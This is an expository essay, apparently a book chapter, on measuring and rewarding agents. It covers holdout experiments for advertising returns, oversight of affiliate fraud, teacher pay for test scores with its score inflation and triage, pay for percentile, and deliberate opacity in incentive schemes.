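Chance alone would make the two groups differ a little. For rare purchases, the standard error of the difference is about the square root of the total number of sales, √(500 + 350) ≈ 29, and the 95% range extends about twice that on either side of the measured difference of 150. The true effect is therefore probably between 93 and 207 sales. The shop can be confident that the advertisement increased sales, but it still doesn't know whether the campaign paid for itself, because 93 sales would bring in only $7,440 and 207 would bring in $16,560.

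With a tenth as many people, the shop might see 50 purchases against 35. The range would then be −3 to 33, so the shop couldn't rule out that the advertisement did nothing.

This shop has an easy job, because its campaign raised sales by 43%. Large companies look for much smaller effects. Lewis and Rao describe a typical campaign in which the average customer spends $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents a person. With a 50% profit margin, it needs to raise spending by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. The expected strength of the evidence is

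t = √(n/2) × (effect / standard deviation)

where n is the number of people in each group and t is how many standard errors separate the effect from zero. A t above about 1.65 counts as evidence that the advertisement worked. With a million people in each group, t is √500,000 × (0.35/75) = 3.3, which is fine. With 100,000 in each, it is 1.04, and the test would miss this quite profitable campaign 74% of the time. Because n is under a square root, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

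Lewis and Rao ran into this problem in 25 real experiments, which cost $2.8 million in total. Only ten were large enough to reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect, and only three were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from none. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the typical range of uncertainty about the return is more than 100 percentage points wide. They caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where an advertisement can make a bigger difference.

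It is tempting to skip the experiment and compare people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't. But advertisers choose their audience. Say an advertisement costs half a cent per person and each extra sale earns $30, so it breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. If 5% of the public would buy anyway, and the people who see the advertisement were already 10% more likely to buy than that, the comparison shows a difference of one in 200. That is 30 times the true effect. (Lewis and Rao say 600 times for a similar example, but that requires a gap of ten percentage points.)

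More data doesn't solve this. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon and Moakler (2022) tried to recover the results of 663 experiments at Facebook without using the holdout groups. They couldn't do it reliably, even with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, far more than an advertiser would have.

### Predicting what an experiment would have found

No company can run an experiment on everything it buys, so recent work uses a few experiments to correct the figures a company routinely collects. TikTok, which advertises to attract new users, had been judging its suppliers by the sign-ups credited to them. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared these credited sign-ups with the results of experiments. In the eight comparisons they published in detail, the credited sign-ups exceeded the real effect by 179% to 334%, so only 23% to 36% of the credited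 users joined because of the advertising.

Li and colleagues at TikTok built a model that estimates the true effect for each day, and its estimates were within 10% of the experimental results in all eight comparisons. After TikTok used these estimates to shift its budgets, the share of credited users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

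Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, did something similar with 2,226 experiments at Meta. Their model explains 88% of the variation in sales caused per dollar, compared with 19% for the common practice of crediting the last advertisement clicked. The improvement in decisions is smaller. Decisions about whether a campaign was worth running differ from those based on the experiment in 8% to 12% of cases when advertisers use the model, and in 12% to 20% when they use last-click credit.

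The model also requires many experiments. With only 50, it explains just 37% of the variation. It is less accurate for advertisers and years outside its data. It predicts from clicks and credited sales, which is safe as long as nobody's pay depends on the prediction. A supplier paid on it would have a reason to produce the kind of clicks that the model associates with real sales. A shop faces a similar problem if it runs one test, finds that three quarters of credited sales are real, and cuts its price per sale by a quarter. The supplier can then look for even more customers who would have bought anyway, so the shop needs to repeat the test.

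A supplier can also get too little credit for the sales it causes. Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, considers people who see a product advertised on a social network but buy it from a marketplace they trust more. If three in ten do this, the network gets credit for only 700 of the 1,000 sales it caused, and the advertiser may wrongly cut its budget. Konitzer works for a company that sells holdout testing, and his argument rests on a model without data, but it is still a reason not to assume that every supplier's figures are inflated. A holdout test also corrects for missing credit, if it counts purchases everywhere.

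The big advertising platforms now encourage such tests. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) calls experiments the "ground truth" but too noisy and coarse to use alone, so Amazon combines them with a model. In 2025 Google cut the minimum budget for a test from about $100,000 to $5,000, according to Search Engine Land's *Google makes incrementality testing easier, cheaper, and faster*. For the large retailer in Lewis and Rao's example, $5,000 would reach about 36,000 people. By their formula, the t-statistic would be 0.6, and a simple comparison would miss the effect about 85% of the time.

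Google addresses this by supplementing the new data with results from past campaigns, as its *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* explains. This helps if the past campaigns resemble the new one. But as Lewis and Rao pointed out about combining campaigns in general, a test that contains little information mostly returns the assumption it started with. Here that assumption comes from past results supplied by Google, which also sells the advertisements.

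### Who checks the suppliers

A merchant can have its own staff decide which affiliates to accept and which to remove, hire an outside specialist to do it, or leave it to the affiliate network that tracks the sales. The network knows the most, because it sees each affiliate's dealings with every merchant, but it also has the worst incentive. In Edelman and Brandi's example, a network charges 30% of commissions for tracking and 20% for management, so it earns 50 cents on every dollar the merchant pays to a cheating affiliate. A specialist charging 20% earns 20 cents, and a salaried employee earns nothing directly.

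To see which mattered more, Edelman and Brandi sent automated browsers to more than 2 million pages in early 2012, looking for affiliates who were cheating any of 4,523 merchants. For 62% of the programmes, they could tell from the contact address who managed them. They separated clear violations, such as cookie-stuffing and software that hijacks visits to a shop, from borderline practices, such as misspelled web addresses and loyalty software.

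| Compared with in-house staff | Network | Outside specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking software (clear) | About 31% less | No clear difference |
| Cookie-stuffing (clear) | No clear difference | About 44% less |
| Misspelled addresses (borderline) | About 40% more | No clear difference |
| Loyalty software (borderline) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

(The percentages convert the published coefficients in the usual way for this type of model.)

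Edelman and Brandi conclude that outsiders are better at catching clear violations, because the main difficulty is finding them, and that in-house staff are better at stopping borderline ones, because that takes motivation. The evidence for in-house staff's advantage is stronger. Networks had significantly more borderline cheating than in-house staff under every set of controls, but their advantage on clear violations becomes statistically uncertain when the two kinds of clear violation are combined and all the controls are included. Outside specialists did at least as well as in-house staff on every kind of violation, so they look like a reasonable choice for a merchant without its own expert.

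A network that ignores clear fraud risks losing the client. eBay ended a seven-year relationship with its network, Commission Junction, after discovering major affiliate fraud. Dunning told the FBI that he had been paying a 10% fee to an account manager there, although the man's role is unclear from the court records. Edelman and Brandi recommend that merchants that do use a network spell out which practices are forbidden, so that borderline cases become clear.

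In-house staff and agencies also have reasons to prefer big numbers. Some staff get a bonus if the affiliate programme grows by 10%, and managers can usually expect more pay for running a larger programme even without a bonus. An agency that charges a percentage of spending loses income when its client stops buying useless advertisements. Someone who has reported a 1,600% return on search advertising would also find it awkward to propose an experiment that might show a loss. It therefore makes sense for the shop to give the test to someone whose pay and reputation don't depend on the advertising budget, such as its finance department.

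The affiliate network LinkShare used to give an award to its fastest-growing affiliates, and three times in a row it had to take the award back because the winner had been stuffing cookies.

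## Rewarding teachers for test results

A school authority that pays for test scores can check them with an *audit test*, much as a shop can check its suppliers' figures with a holdout test. The audit test is a second test of the same knowledge with no reward attached, so teachers have no reason to prepare pupils for it. If scores rise more on the rewarded test than on the audit test, some of the rise is probably *score inflation*, meaning that scores have risen more than pupils' knowledge has.

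Some teachers inflate scores by altering answer sheets, but there are easier ways to do it without falsifying anything. Teachers can drill pupils for a particular test, concentrate on the pupils whose results will count most, or keep the weakest pupils from taking the test.

### Drilling for a familiar test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tested third-graders in a large, poor American school district that published every school's results. They promised not to name it. (Another district pulled out weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.)

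Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave randomly chosen classes a second test and compared each pupil's result with the same pupil's score on Test B. Some classes took Test C. Others took another version of Test B, with the same format but different questions. A third group took a new test that covered the same content with other kinds of questions, including open-ended ones.

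| Second test in maths | School months below Test B | Percentile points below Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Sister version of Test B | 1 | 0 |
| Test C | 7 | 16 |
| New test | 7 | 15 |

The first row is meant to rule out the possibility that pupils did worse on the second test only because it didn't count. If that were the reason, they should also have done worse on the sister version. The result also suggests that pupils had learned the topics and style of one publisher's test, not just memorised particular questions. The new test had harder kinds of questions, so the researchers first calibrated it in two districts where teachers weren't preparing pupils for Test B.

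The district's published results did not show this. The median school's maths score fell by about half a school year when Test B was introduced, then climbed back to roughly its earlier level, so the schools seemed to have recovered. But on Test C, the median school was still four months below its 1986 level. Teachers in 1986 had presumably been preparing pupils for Test C, so the lower score doesn't mean that pupils knew less than they did then.

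The gap also varied a lot between schools. Five of the 36 schools that took Test C scored at least a year lower on it than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Another five did slightly better on Test C. In reading, the gap was smaller on the new test and almost disappeared on Test C. An authority therefore can't correct for inflation by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

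*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) describes how teachers adapt their lessons to a test. In two districts, teachers stopped asking pupils to write and had them look for mistakes in prepared passages instead. Some teachers in Arizona set only maths problems in the format of the test their pupils would take. The skills these pupils practised were somewhat different from what an employer or a parent would mean by writing or maths.

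Test practice can waste pupils' time even if the test still ranks them correctly, as the economist Derek Neal explains in an essay for Education Next. Suppose every school spends three weeks each spring on practice that teaches pupils hardly anything lasting. The best pupils still get the best scores, so scores and knowledge remain highly correlated, but every pupil has lost three weeks of lessons. The loss depends on what teachers would otherwise have done with the time, so it is larger in a good school than in one where little teaching takes place.

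### Concentrating on pupils near the pass mark

Many reward schemes are based on how many pupils pass. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, an American law signed in 2002, a school faced sanctions if too few of its pupils reached the state's standard in reading and maths.

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and five pupils are on course to score 25, 45, 57, 63 and 90. Their teacher has time to help one of them gain five points. The pupils on 25 and 45 would still fail, and those on 63 and 90 would pass anyway, so the scheme rewards the teacher only for helping the pupil on 57. Researchers call this *educational triage*, after the way army doctors decide which of the wounded to treat first.

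Neal and Schanzenbach (*Left Behind By Design*, 2007) looked for triage in Chicago by comparing fifth-graders tested under the new rules with earlier fifth-graders who had done equally well in third grade. Pupils in the middle gained in reading and maths. The weakest pupils, roughly the bottom fifth, did not score higher than their earlier counterparts, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. An earlier local reform that also relied on pass marks had similar effects.

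Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the pass mark determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different abilities. Lowering it would bring a pass within reach of some of the weakest pupils but give teachers less reason to help those in the middle. Concentrating on borderline pupils may be reasonable if pupils need to pass to get a job or continue their education, but it is harder to defend when the pass mark exists only to rate the school.

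Paying for the average score removes the pass mark, but it gives schools a stronger reason to get rid of the pupil scoring 25. The five pupils average 56. Losing that pupil would raise the average to nearly 64 without anyone learning more.

### Removing weak pupils from the test

From the 1996–97 school year, Florida used a new test to identify poorly performing schools. The scores of pupils in most disability categories didn't count. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed pupils in six large counties to see whether schools then classified more of them as disabled.

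The share of pupils in the exempt categories rose from 8.8% in the year before the test to 10.8% three years later. It had been rising before the test too, which makes the effect hard to estimate. If we ignore that trend, testing seems to have raised a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category by 5.6 percentage points. After adjusting for the trend, the estimate is about one point for better-off pupils and five for poor pupils, who tend to score lower.

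Even that estimate may be too high for poor pupils. In the two counties where Figlio and Getzler also had earlier test scores, the difference between poor and better-off pupils shrinks to 1.6 points once each group has its own trend. The timing is more convincing than any of these estimates. Fourth grade was the first in which scores counted, and the share of poor pupils whom schools newly classified as disabled between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. Schools didn't classify noticeably more poor pupils at the other grade transitions that Figlio and Getzler examined, or more of the better-off pupils at any transition.

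Schools also appear to have moved weak pupils between disability categories. Pupils with a speech impairment had to take the test and their scores counted, while pupils with a learning disability were exempt. After testing began, low scorers became more likely to move from a category whose scores counted to one whose scores didn't.

Texas rated schools partly on the pass rates of separate groups, such as Hispanic pupils or those from poor families, so a school could improve its rating by exempting a few pupils in the right group from the test. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, compared groups and schools that stood to gain more or less from exemptions, and found a moderate amount of manipulation. *Accountability Texas-style* (2012) describes other methods. High schools held more pupils back in ninth grade, and more pupils disappeared from the rolls. In elementary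 schools, scores rose on the state's test, but pupils didn't make the same gains on a second, low-stakes test.

Suspending low-scoring pupils on the day of the test is a quicker way to raise a school's results. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports a study by the economist David Figlio of 41,803 incidents in Florida schools. Each incident led to the suspension of two pupils, so Figlio could compare their punishments. Schools suspended low achievers for 2.35 days on average and higher achievers for 1.91. The gap existed all year, perhaps because the low achievers had behaved worse or had longer disciplinary records. But it grew substantially during the testing period, and only in grades where the scores counted.

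Figlio found that in the weeks before the test, by contrast, schools gave weak pupils fewer and shorter suspensions, presumably so that they could join in the cramming. A related study found that Virginia schools under threat of sanctions changed their lunches on test days, adding nutrients that improve short-term mental performance.

Jay Greene, another researcher who had studied Florida's schools, told Education Week that Figlio's finding was valid but the effects were fairly small. He is probably right about the effects on schools' results. A state official argued that schools no longer had this incentive, because since 2002 Florida had rewarded improvement instead of the level of scores. But a school rewarded for improvement still gains by removing a pupil who isn't improving.

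A more reliable remedy is to count every pupil's score. No Child Left Behind tried this by also requiring schools to meet targets for disabled pupils. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would respond by adding "ringers" to the group, such as good pupils with mild dyslexia. A state can also make exclusion expensive for schools. Florida began offering private-school vouchers to every pupil in special education, so a public school that reclassified a pupil risked losing the pupil and the funding.

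### Three trials with different results

All these studies compare schools before and after a change in the rules, when other things may have changed too. Trials avoid this problem by choosing at random which schools get the reward.

*Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2008) reports an experiment with 100 primary schools in rural Kenya, half of which took part in a reward programme. For two years, these schools competed for prizes based on their average scores in the government's exams, and all the teachers of the tested grades in a winning school received one. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. A pupil who missed the exam counted as having done badly, so schools couldn't raise their average by leaving weak pupils out.

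The penalty for missing the exams got more pupils to take them, but just as many dropped out of school. Scores on the exams rose, although the researchers' later article, *Teacher Incentives*, reports no improvement on exams unconnected with the prizes. Teachers did not come to work more often or set more homework, but they held more test-preparation sessions, mostly outside normal school hours. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya* adds that the gains faded after the prizes ended.

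A trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh went much better. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) compared 200 government primary schools that offered bonuses with 100 that didn't. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average scores beyond the first five, so an improvement from 30% to 42% earned them 3,500 rupees. In half of the bonus schools, the payment depended on the scores of the teacher's own pupils, and in the other half on those of the whole school. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

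After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. A gain of 0.27 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. Pupils in the bonus schools were also ahead in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. As in Kenya, the teachers didn't come to work any more often, but they taught more when they were there and held extra classes.

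The gains lasted where teachers were rewarded individually, but bonuses for whole schools had much less effect. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2012) found that pupils who had spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in maths and 0.52 in science. They did better on both new and repeated questions, and on questions that required understanding as well as those they could answer from memory.

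The third trial paid teachers for something simpler, attendance. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied small single-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan. Teachers in the comparison schools earned a fixed 1,000 rupees a month and were absent 42% of the time. The other teachers received a camera that recorded the date and time, and had a pupil photograph them with the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and showed at least eight children. A teacher earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten of these days and another 50 for each day after that, so 20 days of work paid the same as the fixed wage.

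Teacher absence fell by half, to 21%, and after a year pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. The payment rule had one weakness, which was that it worked like a pass mark. A teacher who had worked five days with only four left in the month couldn't reach the eleventh day, so working the remaining days earned nothing extra. Attendance among these teachers jumped when the next month began.

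### Why Kenya and Andhra Pradesh differed

Teachers in both Kenya and Andhra Pradesh responded to the rewards by holding extra sessions to prepare pupils for a test, but only the Indian pupils seem to have learned much from them. The tests probably account for part of the difference. The Kenyan prizes depended on an established government exam, for which teachers could use past papers. The researchers in Andhra Pradesh wrote their own tests and included unfamiliar questions that required understanding, so preparing pupils for them was closer to ordinary teaching.

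The payment rules differed too. A Kenyan teacher shared any prize with colleagues and could work hard all year without winning anything. In Andhra Pradesh, almost any further improvement in the class average earned a little more money, and an individual bonus depended only on the teacher's own pupils. The programmes also differed in length, and a teacher who expects the prizes to stop in two years has little reason to try methods that are slow to show results.

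The comparison isn't quite fair to Kenya, though, because the two programs were checked in different ways. The Kenyan audit used a different exam, which tests directly for score inflation. The Indian results in science and social studies are a less direct check, because a pupil who reads better can do better in both subjects even if some of the improvement in language scores is inflated. The later results on unfamiliar questions are therefore stronger evidence that the Indian gains were real.

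In terms of the multitask model, better reading makes science easier to teach, so a bonus for reading also helped science. Such a benefit is more likely in the first years of school, when many pupils can barely read, than in secondary school, where more hours for physics leave fewer for history.

The cameras worked instead because attendance was hard to fake and closely aligned with what the principal wanted, since a school with one teacher is closed when that teacher is away. In a school where teachers already turn up, the same payment would achieve very little. Rwanda has tried a contract that combined the two approaches, rewarding teachers for their pupils' results and for their own attendance, lesson planning and classroom teaching. Under that contract, a teacher who drilled pupils for the test at the expense of planned lessons would gain on one part of the measure and lose on another.

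### Pay for percentile

Barlevy and Neal designed a payment rule that has no pass mark and allows the authority to change the test completely every year. They call it *pay for percentile*. It works as follows:

1. At the start of the year, match each pupil with all the other pupils in the school system who have the same level of achievement and are in a similar class.
2. At the end of the year, give everyone a new test.
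3. For each pupil, work out what share of the matched pupils he or she did at least as well as.
4. Add up these shares for each teacher's class, and pay the teacher a bonus in proportion to the total, on top of a base salary.

Here is a class of three, with each pupil matched to only four others.

| Pupil | Score at the start | Score at the end | Scores of matched pupils at the end | Share beaten |
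|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | 20 | 41 | 30, 35, 38, 44 | 0.75 |
| Bea | 50 | 58 | 49, 55, 60, 66 | 0.50 |
| Carl | 80 | 82 | 78, 85, 88, 91 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to 1.5. If the authority pays $250 for each full point, the teacher gets a bonus of $375. Carl has the best score in the class but earns his teacher the least, because most pupils who started at his level now score higher than he does. Amal earns her the most, even though his score would probably fall below any ordinary pass mark.

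Because every pupil has rivals of the same standard, the teacher can gain by helping any of them. She can't raise her bonus just by removing Carl from the test, because she is paid on the total of the pupils' shares, which would fall from 1.5 to 1.25. If the authority paid on the average instead, she would again have an incentive to exclude him, since the average would rise from 0.50 to 0.625.

Pay for percentile uses only the order of the scores. If this year's test is so hard that every score halves, Amal still beats the same three pupils and the bonus doesn't change. Test designers can therefore replace every question and change the format too. Under schemes that pay for points gained, they normally have to repeat some questions or keep the format similar so that points can be compared from one year to the next, and teachers can then work out what to drill.

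Barlevy and Neal also show how large the bonus should be. In their simplest model, a pupil's final knowledge is

a′ = g(a) + t + αe + ε

where a is what the pupil knew at the start, t is the teacher's effort on lessons for the whole class, e is the effort spent tutoring that pupil, and α is how productive tutoring is. Luck is ε. Let R be the value to society of one more unit of knowledge. The authority wants the teacher to keep tutoring each pupil until a little more effort would cost her as much as it is worth, which is Rα. A little more effort on lessons is worth RN, where N is the number of pupils, because everyone benefits.

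Now suppose two matched pupils have teachers who work equally hard, so luck decides which pupil wins. Let h be how much one more unit of knowledge raises a pupil's chance of winning. If the prize for winning is X, an extra unit is worth hX to the teacher. The authority should therefore set

X = R/h

which makes an extra unit worth exactly R. Tutoring one pupil then earns the teacher Rα for each unit of effort, and lessons earn RN, just as the authority wants. For example, if one more point raises the chance of winning by two percentage points and is worth $5, the prize should be $5/0.02 = $250. When luck matters more, h is smaller and the prize has to be larger, which could be a problem for teachers who dislike risk.

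The total cost is easy to predict. Every win for one teacher is a loss for another, so the average share of wins is about one half, and the authority pays about $125 per pupil whether everyone improves or nobody does. But for the same reason, the authority can't use the results to tell whether pupils are learning more than last year's did. Barlevy and Neal recommend measuring that with a separate test that carries no rewards, which would also serve as an audit.

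They acknowledge that their scheme does nothing to prevent outright cheating, or to encourage curiosity or creativity if the test doesn't measure them. It also depends on matching pupils fairly. Two pupils with the same score in September may face very different circumstances during the year. Weisbrod (2025), in *Incentives in K-12 Education*, notes that 31% of Maryland high school pupils poor enough for the federal lunch programme were chronically absent, compared with 12% of the others. If the authority matches only on scores, it will pay some teachers less because their pupils are often away. It can match on more characteristics, but then it needs enough pupils of each kind.

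### Pay for percentile in practice

Pay for percentile is complicated enough that teachers might ignore it. *Pay by Design* tested this in 216 schools in western China by assigning teachers to compete under one of three rules. The first ranked them by their class's average score, the second ranked them by its average gain over the year, and the third was pay for percentile. Pay for percentile produced better results than either of the simpler rules, with gains for pupils throughout the class.

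Another Chinese trial gave teachers larger rewards for improving weaker pupils' results. According to *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China*, scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations on average and by 0.15 among low achievers. Teachers also changed how they taught and which parts of the curriculum they covered. An authority that cares most about weak pupils can therefore pay teachers more for those pupils' gains, without using a pass mark.

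Results in Africa were less favourable. In Uganda, some schools encourage weak pupils to leave before the final primary exam, because poor results attract unwelcome attention. Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2022), in *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, offered pay for percentile to sixth-grade maths teachers. The scheme didn't raise maths scores overall, but the share of pupils still attending at a later check rose from 56% to 60%. Scores did improve in schools that had textbooks, which suggests that bonuses do little where teachers lack materials.

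*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared pay for percentile in Tanzania with a simpler scheme that paid teachers whenever a pupil mastered one of several skills, ranging from easy to hard. Both raised scores, but the simpler scheme worked better. It used pass marks, but so many that most pupils were probably close to one. Teachers could also see what each pupil needed to learn next, whereas under pay for percentile the target depends on how well thousands of other pupils do.

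The Chinese trial supports the theory, while the Tanzanian one suggests that teachers respond at least as well to a scheme they can understand. The two results are compatible, because the simpler rules in China gave teachers no particular skills to aim for. A small authority that can't match pupils properly would probably do better to reward teachers for pupils who reach each of several skill levels. It would then have to keep the levels comparable from year to year, which makes the test easier to coach for.

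These trials are mainly evidence about payment rules. They were too short to show whether new questions each year would prevent the kind of score inflation that Koretz and colleagues found in a district where teachers had known the test for years.

### Whether to pay for scores at all

The best argument for test-based rewards is that many schools are bad and other ways of improving them often disappoint. In Andhra Pradesh, schools that offered bonuses did better than schools that received extra resources of similar value. Some benefits also seem to last. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* followed Texas pupils into adulthood and found long-term gains for those whose schools had been in danger of the lowest rating.

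In the same study, better schools trying to earn a higher rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting their low-scoring students, who were later less likely to finish college and earned less. That harm to students is much more serious than an inaccurate school rating. The finding also suggests that an authority might do well to put pressure only on its worst schools.

A large reward can also have no effect. *Teacher Pay for Performance* (Springer and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which maths teachers in Nashville, Tennessee, could earn bonuses of up to $15,000 a year for their pupils' gains, far more than the bonuses available to the Indian teachers. Over three years, their pupils did no better overall than those of teachers who weren't offered a bonus. The Nashville teachers may already have been working about as hard as they could, or may not have known what else to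 do. In either case, there was less room for improvement than in a school where the teacher is often absent.

Weisbrod reviews American experience and argues for weak rewards, because strong ones encourage new kinds of gaming and make that gaming worth hiding. He compares paying schools for test results to paying members of Congress for each bill they pass, which would lead them to split every bill into several. He relies on case studies and admits that rewards can be too small to have any effect, but his advice fits the trials fairly well. The bonus in Andhra Pradesh was small, had no pass mark, and depended on a test that was hard to drill for.

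Some former supporters of strong rewards have also changed their minds. Rothstein quotes the education writers Chester Finn and Diane Ravitch, who had promoted school standards and later admitted that they hadn't foreseen "a basic-skills frenzy". He concludes that policymakers had considered the benefits of rewards without the drawbacks, but not that schools should abandon rewards. Neal, by contrast, complained in 2016 that people were giving up on test-based pay after two decades of badly designed schemes, before anyone had found out what a well-designed one could do.

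## Keeping the agent uncertain about what will be measured

A teacher can drill the likely exam questions only if she can guess them, which is why pay for percentile relies on new questions every year. More generally, a principal can deliberately leave the agent uncertain about which measures will count, or how much. This is called *opacity*, and it can take at least four forms.

| Device | What the agent knows | How a school authority might use it |
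|---|---|---|
| Secret measure | The goal, but not how the authority will check it | Give pupils a test that it hasn't announced |
| Random draw | The list of possible measures | Publish ten topics and draw two by lot for the test |
| Weights chosen afterwards | The measures, but not how much each will count | Test reading and arithmetic, then decide which matters more for the bonus |
| Replacement | The current measure, but not how long it will last | Switch to a different test every so often, without warning |

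### Unseen examinations

School exams are a familiar example of opacity. Students know the syllabus but not the questions, so the safest plan is to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the argument to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote about selection tests for the civil service in 1830. Bentham argued that if candidates couldn't know which part of the field would come up, this would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

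In *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, Bevan and Hood (2004) proposed adding some uncertainty to English hospitals' targets and ratings. People were asking the government to publish the full details of both before each financial year, which Bevan and Hood compared to marking every speed camera with its operating hours and the speed that triggers it. They pointed out that inspectors of care homes already had to make unannounced visits.

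The speed cameras also show when hiding a measure can backfire. Suppose cameras cover a tenth of the roads and the fine is $200. If drivers don't know where the cameras are, they face an average fine of $20 for speeding on any road. Someone who would pay $10 to arrive sooner slows down everywhere, which is better than slowing down only at marked cameras. But someone who would pay $30 speeds everywhere, including outside a school where he would have slowed down for a marked camera. Similarly, a bonus that is too small to make a teacher cover the whole syllabus might still get her to cover the part that will be tested, if that part is announced.

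American law schools show how agents can game a public formula. The magazine U.S. News ranked them by a published formula that gave a weight of 40% to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' success in finding jobs and 15% to faculty resources. According to Ederer and colleagues, schools cut the number of full-time students to raise the median entrance score, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent about key methodology details", though it was still publishing the weights in 2013.

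### Why known rates let the agent specialise

Ederer and colleagues model an agent with two tasks, where only the agent knows which one he finds easier. The principal wants both done and can measure both. Pay is again linear, a fixed sum plus a constant rate per point.

A teacher who prepares pupils for tests in reading and arithmetic may find one subject easier to teach. Suppose each unit of effort on the harder subject is λ times as burdensome as a unit on the easier one. If she puts effort e into the easier subject and h into the harder one, her total burden is ½(e + λh)². The examples below use λ = 1.5.

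If the authority pays the same rate for both subjects, the teacher teaches only the easier one. The authority could get her to teach both by paying 1.5 times as much for the harder subject, but it doesn't know which subject is harder.

The authority might offer teachers a choice of two contracts. One pays 10 per point in reading and 15 in arithmetic, and the other pays 15 in reading and 10 in arithmetic. The first is meant to make teachers who find arithmetic hard willing to teach both subjects. These teachers choose the second instead, because it pays more for the subject they find easier, and they teach only reading. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear rates can get both kinds of teacher to work on both subjects.

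### Tossing a coin between two pay formulas

Now suppose the authority announces that it will toss a coin after the tests. The bonus will depend only on reading if the coin lands heads, and only on arithmetic if it lands tails.

A teacher who doesn't mind risk still specialises, because an even chance of earning 25 per point is worth the same to her as 12.5 for certain. But a teacher who dislikes risk worries about the coin landing on the subject she has neglected. She can insure herself by working on both. When she does, her efforts satisfy two equations:

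e + λh = b/(1 + λ)

e − h = ln λ/(rb)

Here b is the rate for the subject that the coin selects, and r is her dislike of risk. The second equation shows that the gap between the subjects shrinks when she dislikes risk more, when more money depends on the coin, or when she has only a slight preference between the subjects.

Suppose b is 25 and both tests are exact. A teacher with r = 0.01 would give up about 0.5 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 10, and one with r = 0.002 would give up about 0.1. One unit of effort on each subject is worth 25 in total to the authority. The last two columns of the table give the surplus, which is the value of the teacher's effort to the authority minus her burden and the cost of the risk she bears. In one column only the weaker subject counts, perhaps because pupils can't move up without both. In the other column, a unit of effort on either subject is worth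 12.5, regardless of what happens in the other subject.

| Contract | Effort on easier subject | Effort on harder subject | Surplus if only the weaker subject counts | Surplus if the subjects add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate of 12.5 for each | 12.5 | 0 | −78.1 | 78.1 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.01 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 31.7 | 52.0 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.002 | 8.9 | 0.8 | −41.3 | 60.1 |
| Authority knows which is harder and pays 10 and 15 | 4 | 4 | 50 | 50 |

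When only the weaker subject counts, the coin toss makes a disastrous bonus useful if the teacher dislikes risk enough. The best menu of known rates would bring the authority only about 5.6, because it gets balanced work from one kind of teacher and overpays the other.

The cost of risk is higher for the less cautious teacher (10.2) than for the more cautious one (2.0) because she leaves herself much more exposed to the coin flip.

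The authority could pay a fraction k of the full rate for the other subject instead of ignoring it. This would expose the teacher to less risk but give her less reason to balance her work. The fraction has to be below 1/λ, here two thirds, or she will specialise anyway.

### When the coin toss costs more than it saves

The table also shows when opacity is a mistake. If the values of the subjects simply add up, the authority should let each teacher specialise. If it knows which subject a teacher finds harder, it can adjust the rates and avoid exposing her to the risk. And if r falls below about 0.0016, she ignores the harder subject despite the coin toss.

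A coin toss also makes ordinary luck in test scores more expensive. With known rates, bad luck in reading and good luck in arithmetic partly cancel out. They can't when all the money depends on one test, so in this example the cost of luck doubles if the two tests' errors are independent. Ederer and colleagues therefore find that opacity works best when the measures are precise or their errors tend to go in the same direction.

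Their result also depends on pay being linear. They acknowledge that if the principal could use any formula, a known one would always do better than the coin toss, but they argue that it would be complicated and hard for agents to understand. Such a formula can sometimes be simple, though. In the example, the authority could pay 25 per point on whichever score is lower. The teacher would then put 4 units into each subject, with no coin toss and no added risk. Real scores are noisier, and points in reading may not be comparable with points in arithmetic, but a school authority should probably consider this formula before using a coin toss.

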